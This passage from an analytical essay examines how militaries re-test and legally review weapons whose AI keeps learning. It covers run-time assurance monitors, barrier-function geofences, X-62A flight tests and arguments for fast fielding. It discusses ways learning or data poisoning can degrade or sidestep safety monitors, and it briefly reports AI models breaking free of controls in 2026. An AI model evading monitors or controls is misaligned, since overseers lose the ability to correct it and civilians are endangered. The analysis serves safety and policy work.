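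The Pentagon has tried to reduce the number of reviews for one class of weapon, counter-drone systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on these systems on 28 September 2026, summarized in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, and later issued a corrected copy, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the official announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

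This is sensible if it stops the navy from repeating the army's work on an identical gun. For learned software, its effect depends on whether "configuration" includes the model's weights. If it does, a retrained version is a new configuration and can have a new review. If it doesn't, somebody has to decide that the retraining created a new risk before holding the review that would have found it. A quick regression test of every new version would avoid this problem, since the results could show whether a full review was necessary.

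### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Legal reviews of weapons raise the same difficulty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify how much an existing weapon must change before it counts as new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews addresses this by including weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review.

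The United States has not joined the protocol, but Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews, including reviews of any "intended" modification. Offline retraining fits that description, but a change that a weapon acquires through online learning does not obviously fit it, even if someone intended the weapon to learn.

A lawyer who approves a weapon relies on certain facts about it, so it makes sense to review the weapon again when one of those facts changes. Suppose a lawyer approves a drone for daytime use in open desert, on the understanding that it wrongly accepts as targets no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. If a retrained version wrongly accepts 0.8 in 1,000 under the same conditions, the original conclusion still holds, but if the figure is 1.3, the lawyer needs to look again. A new review is also needed if a commander wants to use the old version in a town, even though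 the model is unchanged, because the desert figure is not evidence of how the drone will perform there. The method works only if the lawyer records these facts at the time of approval, so that a tester with no legal training can tell when one of them has changed.

Re-testing also depends on someone noticing that the system or its operating conditions have changed. This is easy with offline retraining, because the engineers know they have installed a new model. With online learning, or when the enemy changes its behaviour, the army depends on monitoring. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, the Department of Defense requires a monitoring regime that covers changes in the environment, in the data the weapon receives and in how people use it.

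Practice may fall short of this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey also concerned a 2021 memorandum on responsible AI, which is less binding than a directive. Still, three in ten is a poor result, because the decision to re-test may depend on this monitoring.

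Other states have accepted a version of the same duty. In November 2023 the US State Department issued the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A year later the Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan but not China or Russia. The declaration asks states to ensure, "through processes such as monitoring", that the critical safety features of "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI have not been degraded.

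The wording resembles the Pentagon's rule on re-testing, but it applies to all military AI, not only weapons. It is also weaker, because a state could comply by monitoring a system that keeps learning in the field. Re-testing is meant to find a degraded safety feature before anyone uses the new version, whereas monitoring finds it while the system is in use. That may be acceptable for a logistics program, but with a weapon the first sign of the fault might be an attack on the wrong vehicle.

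### How civil regulators treat learning

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have faced the same question about products that can kill people by accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then fix before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. Existing certification methods suit the first kind better because they depend on the aircraft in service matching the approved design. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, also from 2024, goes further and excludes online learning from its guidance. A manufacturer that wanted to fly a system that keeps learning would have no agreed way to show that it was safe.

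The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more flexible. A company that applies to sell an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary process. Congress expressly authorized these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

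A plan of this kind would suit some military updates. A manufacturer might propose to retrain a truck classifier on new pictures of vehicle types already on the target list, keep everything else the same, and install the result only if it met fixed error limits on test images the manufacturer had never seen. Reviewers would examine the procedure once, and each new version could then go into service if it passed the test. Adding a new type of target would need a new review.

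The comparison with medicine has limits. Unlike a patient, an enemy may disguise its vehicles to deceive the system. A hospital can also often find out later whether a diagnosis was correct, while an army may never learn what was inside a vehicle it destroyed. A change control plan for a weapon would therefore have to rely more on tests before installation and less on results from use, which would make it weakest where the enemy has done something new.

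### Small changes that add up

Re-testing every change does not by itself stop a weapon from drifting. Suppose that a programme retrains its classifier every month and rejects any version whose rate of wrongly accepted civilian vehicles is more than 10 per cent higher than the previous version's. The rule looks strict, but if every version uses the whole allowance, the rate after n updates is

r(n) = r(0) × 1.1ⁿ

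Starting from 1 in 1,000, the rate reaches about 3.1 in 1,000 after a year and 9.8 in 1,000 after two. By then the weapon is nearly ten times as dangerous to civilians as the one the lawyers approved, although every version passed its test. This is the worst case, because real updates would not all raise the rate. But an enemy who could slip misleading examples into the training data would try to cause it while staying under the threshold.

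Also comparing each version with the approved one would keep the limit at 1.1 in 1,000 however many updates there were. The Pentagon's senior review already works this way, but the rule on re-testing requires only that safety features "have not been degraded", without specifying since when. The counter-drone memorandum may make this worse because, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it tells officials to use earlier approvals and test data to speed up "comparable" decisions. Each version may be comparable with the one before it even if the twentieth is not comparable with the first.

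To make the right comparison, an army has to keep the approved version and know what has happened since. Since September 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These rules cover AI that helps write code, not models that learn in the field, but a similar record for fielded models would be easy to keep.

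The 2023 version of the directive also added a requirement that a weapon's technologies and data sources be transparent, auditable and explainable to the relevant staff. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security think tank, linked the addition to deep learning, whose systems often lack transparency. An audit can establish what data went into a new version and who approved it, but the army still has to test the version to find out what it will do. Working out how many tests that takes is a separate statistical problem.

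### Frozen weights and a changing memory

A more basic objection is that a system with a memory can still change its behaviour after its weights are frozen. A regression test on a clean copy of the planning assistant would not have revealed the effect of its note about the north road.

Testing the assistant with every possible memory is impractical. If its memory held only 20 facts, each either true or false, there would be 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. At a minute for each simulated test, one computer would need about two years, and a thousand computers less than a day. With 40 facts, the same thousand computers would need about two thousand years. Testers can skip most combinations because most facts have nothing to do with one another, but they have to know which ones do. Notes in ordinary language are harder to test because there is no fixed list of what they might contain.

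The US definition of an operating state is broad enough to include memory, since stored notes are variables that reflect the status of the system. Applied literally, the definition would require new tests whenever a guided missile updated its estimate of a target's position, so officials would have to distinguish tracking from learning, just as supporters of a ban must.

Supporters of freezing can extend their rule to cover part of this. An army could erase a system's memory before each mission or restore a version that testers had examined. It could also test the system over the full length of a mission, so that notes had time to accumulate. Resetting the memory would prevent drift from one mission to the next, but it would also discard useful information, such as the position of a hospital that the last patrol discovered, unless a person checked the notes and chose which to keep, much as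 engineers approve updates to a system's weights.

The memory would still change during a mission. Designers could shorten the mission, or let the system store only a few kinds of fact, such as positions and times. They could also prevent stored notes from affecting which objects the system treats as targets, but that barrier would have to keep working as the memory changes.

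## The case for letting systems learn inside an enforced boundary

Aircraft engineers have a method, called run-time assurance, for limiting a system whose weights or memory keep changing. They put a small, fixed piece of software between the learned controller and the machine that can overrule any command that would break a limit. If this software works, the limit holds whatever the controller commands, so nobody has to test every state the controller might reach.

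Its best-known use protects people from their own mistakes. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce the method. Auto GCAS had to determine where the aircraft and the ground were and whether there was still room to pull up, but not why the pilot had stopped flying.

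The monitor's independence from the main controller also makes the method attractive for machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, because the proof never relied on it. A programme could retrain its flight controller a hundred times and verify the monitor once. This claim goes further than the position of civil regulators who approve certain changes in advance, since they still want each new version tested. But Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

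### How the monitor takes over

The simplest design has a primary controller, which may learn, and a backup controller, which carries out one plain manoeuvre such as braking to a hover. A monitor checks each command from the primary controller, and a switch determines which controller's command reaches the motors. Many times a second, the software goes through these steps:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
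2. The monitor calculates where the machine would be a moment later if it carried out that command.
3. Starting from this predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre and checks that the machine would stay within its limits until it reached a safe condition.
4. If the check succeeds, the switch lets the command through unchanged. If it fails, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

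Suppose the machine starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre would succeed. Every command that passes the check leads to another such state, so the backup manoeuvre is still available when a command fails the check. This holds however erratic the primary controller is, provided that the monitor's predictions are correct.

The backup controller can be unreliable too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks the backup plans while the system runs, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the backup controller always produces a good one. If the backup controller fails to find a new safe plan, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. One of the paper's case studies uses neural networks to prevent collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes produce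 unsafe commands.

### The safe set, and a drone approaching a geofence

A machine can be inside its limits and already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can stay within its limits from then on. They describe it with a function h of the state x (position, speed and so on), chosen so that the safe set consists of the states where

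h(x) ≥ 0

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a geofence at speed v, is a distance d away, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), so a suitable function is

h = d − v²/10

The quantity h is the distance that would remain between the drone and the fence if the drone braked fully now. At 20 m/s, it needs 40 m to stop. If it is 60 m from the fence, h is 20 m and the drone is safe. If it is 30 m away, h is −10 m and the drone will cross the fence even if it brakes fully.

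Real equipment also takes time to respond. If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking, the drone covers another 10 m. The monitor must therefore act at

v²/(2 × 5) + v × 0.5 = 40 + 10 = 50 m

This calculation does not depend on the learned controller's weights, memory or training data. If the drone's top speed is 20 m/s, 50 m is enough whatever the controller has learned. If the drone can fly faster, a careful designer must assume that the controller ordered full acceleration just before the monitor stepped in. At 5 m/s², the drone would reach 22.5 m/s during the half-second delay and need about 61 m in all to stop.

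Braking as hard as possible at the last moment is safe but crude. A control barrier function restricts the commands gradually as the machine gets closer to the boundary. It requires that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The designers choose α, which is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. This allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary but prevents it from falling at all at the boundary. If α(h) = kh, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−kt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

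For the drone, if u is its acceleration towards the fence, the rate of change of h is −v − (v/5)u. Taking k as 0.5 per second and leaving out the delay, the condition at 20 m/s becomes 20 + 4u ≤ 0.5h. It gives these limits on the controller:

| Distance to the fence | h | What the controller may do at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s², if the drone can fly faster |
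| 80 m | 40 m | Hold its speed or slow down |
| 60 m | 20 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

The software then usually picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller asked for. Hobbs and colleagues regard this as smoother than a plain switch, which can flip rapidly between controllers (engineers call this chatter) and wear out the machinery. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that barrier filters can chatter too and need more computing, and it favours switching for small computers that have to react fast. The choice between the two matters less than whether the model of the machine is right. If a tailwind or a worn motor reduces the drone's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 60 m in all to stop, and a monitor that acts at 50 m will let it cross the fence by 10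 m.

Designers can add a margin for such errors, at the cost of airspace that the drone could otherwise have used.

### What the flight tests covered

Most of the recent flight evidence comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023). Four developers supplied some of the agents through a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and these agents behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the programme had completed 21 flights, and the X-62A was flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each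 other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

Engineers trained these agents on the ground but changed them very often. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes daily retraining, with software updated overnight and flown the next morning. Engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). This is still offline retraining, but the pace would leave little time for a full round of regression tests.

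The pace was acceptable partly because an older system could stop the agents from causing an accident. The X-62A has "safety trips" that check more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot, according to The Air Current. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed machine learning. This arrangement is close to what supporters of an enforced boundary propose, except that the last backup is a person in the cockpit.

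Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That is a good sign about the agents, but it also means the dogfights gave little evidence about how well the protections would work against an agent that persistently gave dangerous commands.

A later series of flights tested this more directly, with a person in the role of the dangerous controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a system based on control barrier functions on the X-62A and flew it five times in September 2024. Their software predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and uses the prediction to calculate h. It then blends two commands:

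command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises to 1 at the boundary. Test pilots tried to cross a geofence, descend below a floor of 18,700 feet and climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and they pulled harder on the stick than a 4 g limit allowed. The system completed all 14 test points. The aircraft did not cross the geofence or the altitude limits, but it exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g.

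The overshoots came from a simplification in the model. The engineers limited the g-force that the software commanded and assumed that the aircraft's controls would follow with a simple lag, but the real controls were more complicated. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that an extra margin would have prevented the overshoots. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the software sometimes intervened earlier than necessary.

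A hostile pilot can reasonably stand in for a controller that has learned something dangerous, because the mathematics is the same for both. But a pilot makes a few dozen attempts in a week, while a learner might make millions in simulation and find gaps in the rule that no pilot would. Simulations have partly addressed this difference. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network trained by trial and error in charge of a simulated X-62A, and a barrier filter kept the aircraft within its limits after engineers tuned the filter's settings.

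Testing continued in April 2026, when the Test Pilot School tried enhanced safety rules that stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by the user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) claims 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. Test pilots still fly aboard to disengage the AI if necessary, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

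Controllers that change during a flight have a longer history, which includes a fatal crash. The X-15 rocket plane that crashed on 15 November 1967 had a controller that continually adjusted its own gains, which set how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. The aircraft went into a spin at very high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the controller then began to oscillate rapidly with its gains too high, and the aircraft could not pull out of its dive. It broke up, and Adams died. The accident had other causes, including an electrical disturbance and probably a misread instrument. It is also a hard case for run-time assurance. By the time the controller failed, there may have been no simple manoeuvre that would have saved the aircraft, so a monitor would have had to act before the spin.

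NASA returned to the idea in the 2000s with a modified F-15 whose neural network learned in flight. Engineers simulated control-system failures, and the network altered the commands to compensate. It made the aircraft more stable after one simulated failure, but its adjustments kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred instead of settling. These flights were closer to online learning than the dogfights were, although the network was learning to fly a damaged aircraft and had no part in choosing targets.

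### Limits that no sensor can measure

The geofence example works because position and speed are physical quantities, and engineers know roughly how large the errors in measuring them are. Several restrictions the CCW experts listed are of this kind. A monitor can limit a mission's area with a position sensor, its duration with a clock, and the number of attacks with a counter. Limits on the types of target are much harder to enforce.

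No sensor measures whether someone is a civilian. An engineer could write h as a threshold minus the estimated probability that an object is civilian, but the estimate would have to come from a classifier. The inequality would then hold for the classifier's estimate, even if that estimate was wrong. In the invented bus example, learning had corrupted that estimate.

Designers could give the monitor its own frozen copy of the drone's classifier. This would have prevented the attack on the bus, but it would also block attacks on any real truck that the drone had correctly learned to recognize since the copy was made. The drone could then attack only what both classifiers accepted, so learning could make it more cautious but could not add new targets. Many commanders would see that as losing most of the benefit, though it may be the right trade-off for a weapon.

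Surrender creates a further difficulty. The law of war forbids attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and a soldier can do that in a second or two by dropping a rifle and raising both hands. A barrier condition depends on h falling gradually, so that the monitor has time to respond, but in this case no quantity falls towards zero beforehand. If a missile is already on its way, the only possible backup is to divert it, and not every missile can be diverted. A wounded soldier who can no longer fight is also protected and may make no gesture at all.

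When the decision is whether to attack, the backup is usually simple because the weapon can hold its fire. But a ship may be lost if the gun defending it against incoming missiles holds fire, so the gun's designers can't assume that inaction is harmless, as a geofence designer can with braking.

Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence would avoid the ground, even if that meant crossing the fence. That is sensible on a test range, but near a hostile border a government might rather lose the drone than let it cross. Engineers should not have to make that choice alone.

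### Monitoring a classifier that retrains itself

Even if nobody can write a formula for "civilian", engineers can try to detect when a classifier has become unreliable. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea et al., 2023) describes an attempt to do this for the US Navy, which wanted software to track activity on its ships' decks. The system keeps a reserved set of weights alongside an active set that learns. It can replace the reserved weights only if the new ones meet its safety and performance standards and the reserved ones either fail those standards or perform worse. Operators can turn off the human approval step. The system's monitor also re-runs a stored test set to check for forgetting, and can warn users, trigger more training or shut the system down.

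The experiments used pictures of handwritten-style digits, which the team rotated to imitate a changing environment. They trained one classifier on 80 images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It scored 100 per cent on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent on those rotated by 90 to 120. The team then tested whether retraining could keep up as the rotation increased. Retraining made little difference in a series they described as quickly changing, but helped considerably in one they described as slowly changing.

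The evidence for that contrast is weak. Goodman and colleagues ran each series only three times, and their descriptions are hard to reconcile with the numbers. The "quick" series moved by 10 degrees at each step, and the "slow" one by 5 to 20. The experiment does not establish that retraining fails when the world changes faster than the data arrives, though that is plausible. The researchers called for a harder dataset and more rigorous tests, with images like those from a carrier's cameras.

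Their most important finding for weapons may be a limitation they mention in passing. A monitor cannot directly measure a classifier's accuracy on live data, because nobody has supplied the right answers. The Navy system used indirect measures instead, such as the classifier's confidence and how closely a new image resembled its training images. In the experiments, confidence tended to rise and fall with accuracy. In the bus example, however, the wrong label raised the confidence score, so a monitor that used confidence alone would have recorded an improvement. Comparing the bus with trusted pictures of trucks might have revealed the error, provided the learner could not add the bus to those pictures.

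A geofence monitor can therefore reduce the need to re-test the controller, but not the classifier. The Pentagon framework by Kapusta and colleagues similarly makes approval depend on continued oversight, and it calls for re-testing the system periodically or when an event warrants it.

### Keeping the monitor out of the learner's reach

All of this assumes that learning cannot change the monitor. Engineers can deny the learner write access to the monitor's code, run the monitor on a separate computer, and send every command through it. These measures prevent learning from changing the monitor directly, but it can still do so indirectly.

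One link between the learner and the monitor is the information the monitor uses. If a learned estimate of the drone's position shifts by 15 m, the fence in effect shifts by 15 m too. Another link is a shared processor, because a growing model can slow the monitor. If the delay rises from half a second to a full second, the drone needs 60 m of room instead of 50. Separate sensors and processors remove most of these links, but they add weight and cost, which matter on a small drone.

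People can also remove a monitor that annoys them. While the US Air Force was developing Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They also set the timing through tests with pilots, so that the system would act only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Designers of a monitor for a learning weapon would face the same pressure to avoid interfering, and a fixed limit would get in the weapon's way more often as it learned to do more.

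Some rules that suit a piloted aircraft would be wrong for a learning drone. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which is reasonable because a trained pilot is still flying. If a learning drone followed that rule, a failed monitor would leave the untrusted controller flying with nothing to check it. It would be safer to require the drone to stop attacking and land, or return home, whenever its monitor fails. But an enemy who could jam the monitor's position signal could then ground every drone in range, and a commander losing drones that way would have a strong reason to switch the rule off.

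## The case for rapid change in the field under existing law

A ban, a freeze and an enforced boundary all hamper an army in some way, and in a war this may get some of its own soldiers killed. People who favour rapid change do not usually deny that a learning system can surprise its owners, but they think that the enemy's changes are the more urgent danger, that existing law already forbids the worst weapons, and that hardly any army wants a weapon that retrains itself in flight.

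### What happens to a frozen model when the enemy changes

A trained model recognizes things that resemble its training examples. If the enemy puts new netting over its trucks, the images stop resembling those examples, and a frozen model makes more mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. The group warns that such a model can give wrong answers with high confidence, so its operators may not notice the drop in accuracy.

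How much this matters depends on how fast engineers can retrain the model. Suppose that a drone's software recognizes 90 per cent of enemy vehicles when it is up to date, but only 60 per cent after the enemy adopts a new disguise. If the enemy does this every T days, and engineers need L days to install a retrained model (with L no greater than T), the average rate is

average = 90 − 30 × L/T

If the disguise changes every 60 days and retraining takes 30, the average is 75 per cent. Cutting retraining to 10 days raises the average to 85 per cent, while adding 15 days of tests to the 30-day cycle lowers it to 67.5 per cent. If the cycle takes 60 days or more, the drone is always one disguise behind. These numbers are invented, but they show why a delay that seems short in peacetime can matter a great deal at the front.

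In March 2026, Ukraine gave allied governments and defence companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage, and it adds more than five terabytes a day, according to the broadcaster DW. Footage becomes useful for training once it is labelled. Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data* describes a platform called Avengers Labs, where companies can train models on millions of labelled frames from combat missions.

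Developers send their training and validation code to a secure platform, where the training takes place, and they cannot copy the footage, as Yurii Myronenko of the defence ministry explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. Validation means checking a model on examples it did not train on, so a retrained model gets at least some testing. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* especially emphasises countering Shahed-type attack drones. The ministry credits the real combat data with making target recognition much more accurate, although it is promoting the platform.

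The models are retrained offline. The finished versions go into drones and other equipment as software updates, and also into Delta, the command system that Ukrainian forces use to identify and engage targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, confirmed in March 2026 that battlefield data trains Delta's targeting models (Küsters and Conradie, 2026, *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*).

The length of a cycle is harder to establish. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the front-line innovation cycle at months, or sometimes weeks. That figure covers developing whole products, so a software update alone may well be quicker, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for it. More footage will not necessarily shorten the cycle. In *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, AI developers and drone makers told Euromaidan Press that the quality of battlefield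 data is very uneven. One of them described labelling and cleaning the data and training the model as the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work.

People still make many of the decisions. They choose the footage, set the standard that a new model must meet, and decide when to install it. With terminal guidance, an operator usually picks the target and the software steers the drone through the last stretch of flight, where jamming may cut the radio link. The human role is less clear in other systems. For example, Ukrinform lists the control of "autonomous firing positions" among the uses of AI at the front, but we can't tell from that name whether a person approves each shot.

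The Ukrainian case supports retraining more strongly than it supports leaving out the tests. Fast retraining can produce the same untested change as online learning. In the bus example, one drone learned to attack buses because of a faulty sensor. If annotators repeatedly made the same mistake in a shared training set, engineers could install the error on every drone in the fleet overnight. They could also remove it from every drone by reinstalling the old version, which is an advantage over online learning, but only after someone noticed the error. A validation score might not reveal it, because the validation examples could contain the same wrong labels.

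Combat data from one war may also be less useful elsewhere. The analyst Bendett told Resilience Media that nothing is more varied than hundreds of years' worth of data from the world's most active battlefield. The footage surely contains a great variety of camouflage, weather and jamming, but probably far less ordinary civilian traffic than a city at peace, because civilians leave the front if they can. An ally that trained a weapon on this footage and used it in a crowded port would have a version of the Houston problem, with the weapon making mistakes about civilians.

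### Delay as a risk

The US government has adopted the argument against delay as policy. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.)

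Hegseth ordered officials to arrange with AI companies to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also started seven projects and required each to give a first demonstration within six months. One is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Another develops AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. He wanted feedback from operators within days across the department, and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

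The 30-day deadline covers general-purpose commercial models, not a drone's truck classifier. But a planning assistant that recommends targets may well run on a commercial model. If security checks and installation took three weeks, testers would have nine days to find out whether a new version had changed the recommendations.

The strategy's treatment of testing is worrying, though its wording is unclear. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation, among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing among the things that slow the department down, though he may have meant removing whatever holds up the testers. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement that is not in statute. The Pentagon's duty to re-test a changed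 weapon comes from a directive, so the strategy, read literally, would let the board waive it unless a statute separately required the test. The Senate committee's proposal to write the existing weapon reviews into law would prevent the board from waiving them.

In the summer of 2026 some commercial AI models broke free of their controls. By early August White House officials were working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The Pentagon does not appear to have relaxed the 30-day deadline. On 31 August it announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini on its AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons, KJZZ reported. The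 Pentagon's responsible AI division had authority to hire ten people but had hired only three by February.

The largest change followed a dispute between the government and the AI company Anthropic, and had little to do with those incidents. Anthropic prohibits the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. According to Varella (2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), the government designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to change its terms. By September, according to Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models in a "fast-tracked" migration due to finish by October. Replacing one company's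 model with another's is a much bigger change than a monthly update, and test results for the old model would be poor evidence about the new one.

Whether delay is the greater risk depends on the system. Suppose that a test takes t days and that each day of waiting costs D lives. Suppose also that an update has a serious fault with probability p, that the test would catch such a fault with probability q, and that an uncaught fault would cost H lives before anyone corrected it. The test saves lives on balance if

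p × q × H > D × t

Suppose an update to a drone that intercepts attack drones over a city would save one life every ten days. Delaying it five days for a test would then lose half a life on average. If 1 update in 20 is seriously faulty, the test catches 80 per cent of such faults, and an uncaught fault kills 10 people, the test saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 lives on average, so it would be better to install the update at once. If an uncaught fault would kill 20 people, the test saves 0.8 lives and is worth the wait. Hegseth's statement amounts to a claim that delay always loses more lives than testing saves, which can't be true of every system, and he gave no estimates for any.

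The people at risk may also differ between weapons. With an interceptor, many of the people endangered by waiting live in the same city as those endangered by a faulty update. With a drone that attacks ground vehicles, waiting mostly endangers the army's own soldiers, while a faulty update may kill civilians on the other side, whom the law requires a commander to take into account. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar distinction in its proposal to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. The proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems and let commanders waive the rule.

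### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that oppose a new treaty can argue that existing law already covers learning weapons. If people can limit such a weapon's effects as humanitarian law requires, they may use it lawfully, and if they cannot, the law already forbids it. A special ban on learning would therefore either repeat the existing rule or prohibit a weapon that people could use lawfully. The ICRC's case against learning weapons relies on the same rule against indiscriminate weapons, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to in their speeches.

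Russia makes the argument most bluntly. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that Russia did "not see any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by Gerald Mako, lists measures that Russia considers suitable: limits on targets, area, time and scale, realistic testing, and a way to switch the weapon off. The list is close to the one in the CCW experts' draft, but Russia rejects an international standard for applying it.

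The United States also relies on existing law, but its delegates have spent more effort explaining how that law applies. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella, whose organization campaigns for a treaty. Other delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. The phrase has a particular weakness when a weapon learns, because a commander could act in good faith on a test report that was accurate in May without knowing that the weapon had changed in June.

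The dilemma also assumes that someone has determined whether people can limit the weapon's effects, and that the answer stays correct as the weapon learns. States have not agreed on when a change requires a new legal review. The United States acknowledged this gap in September, when its delegate listed "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed" among the topics that needed more time.

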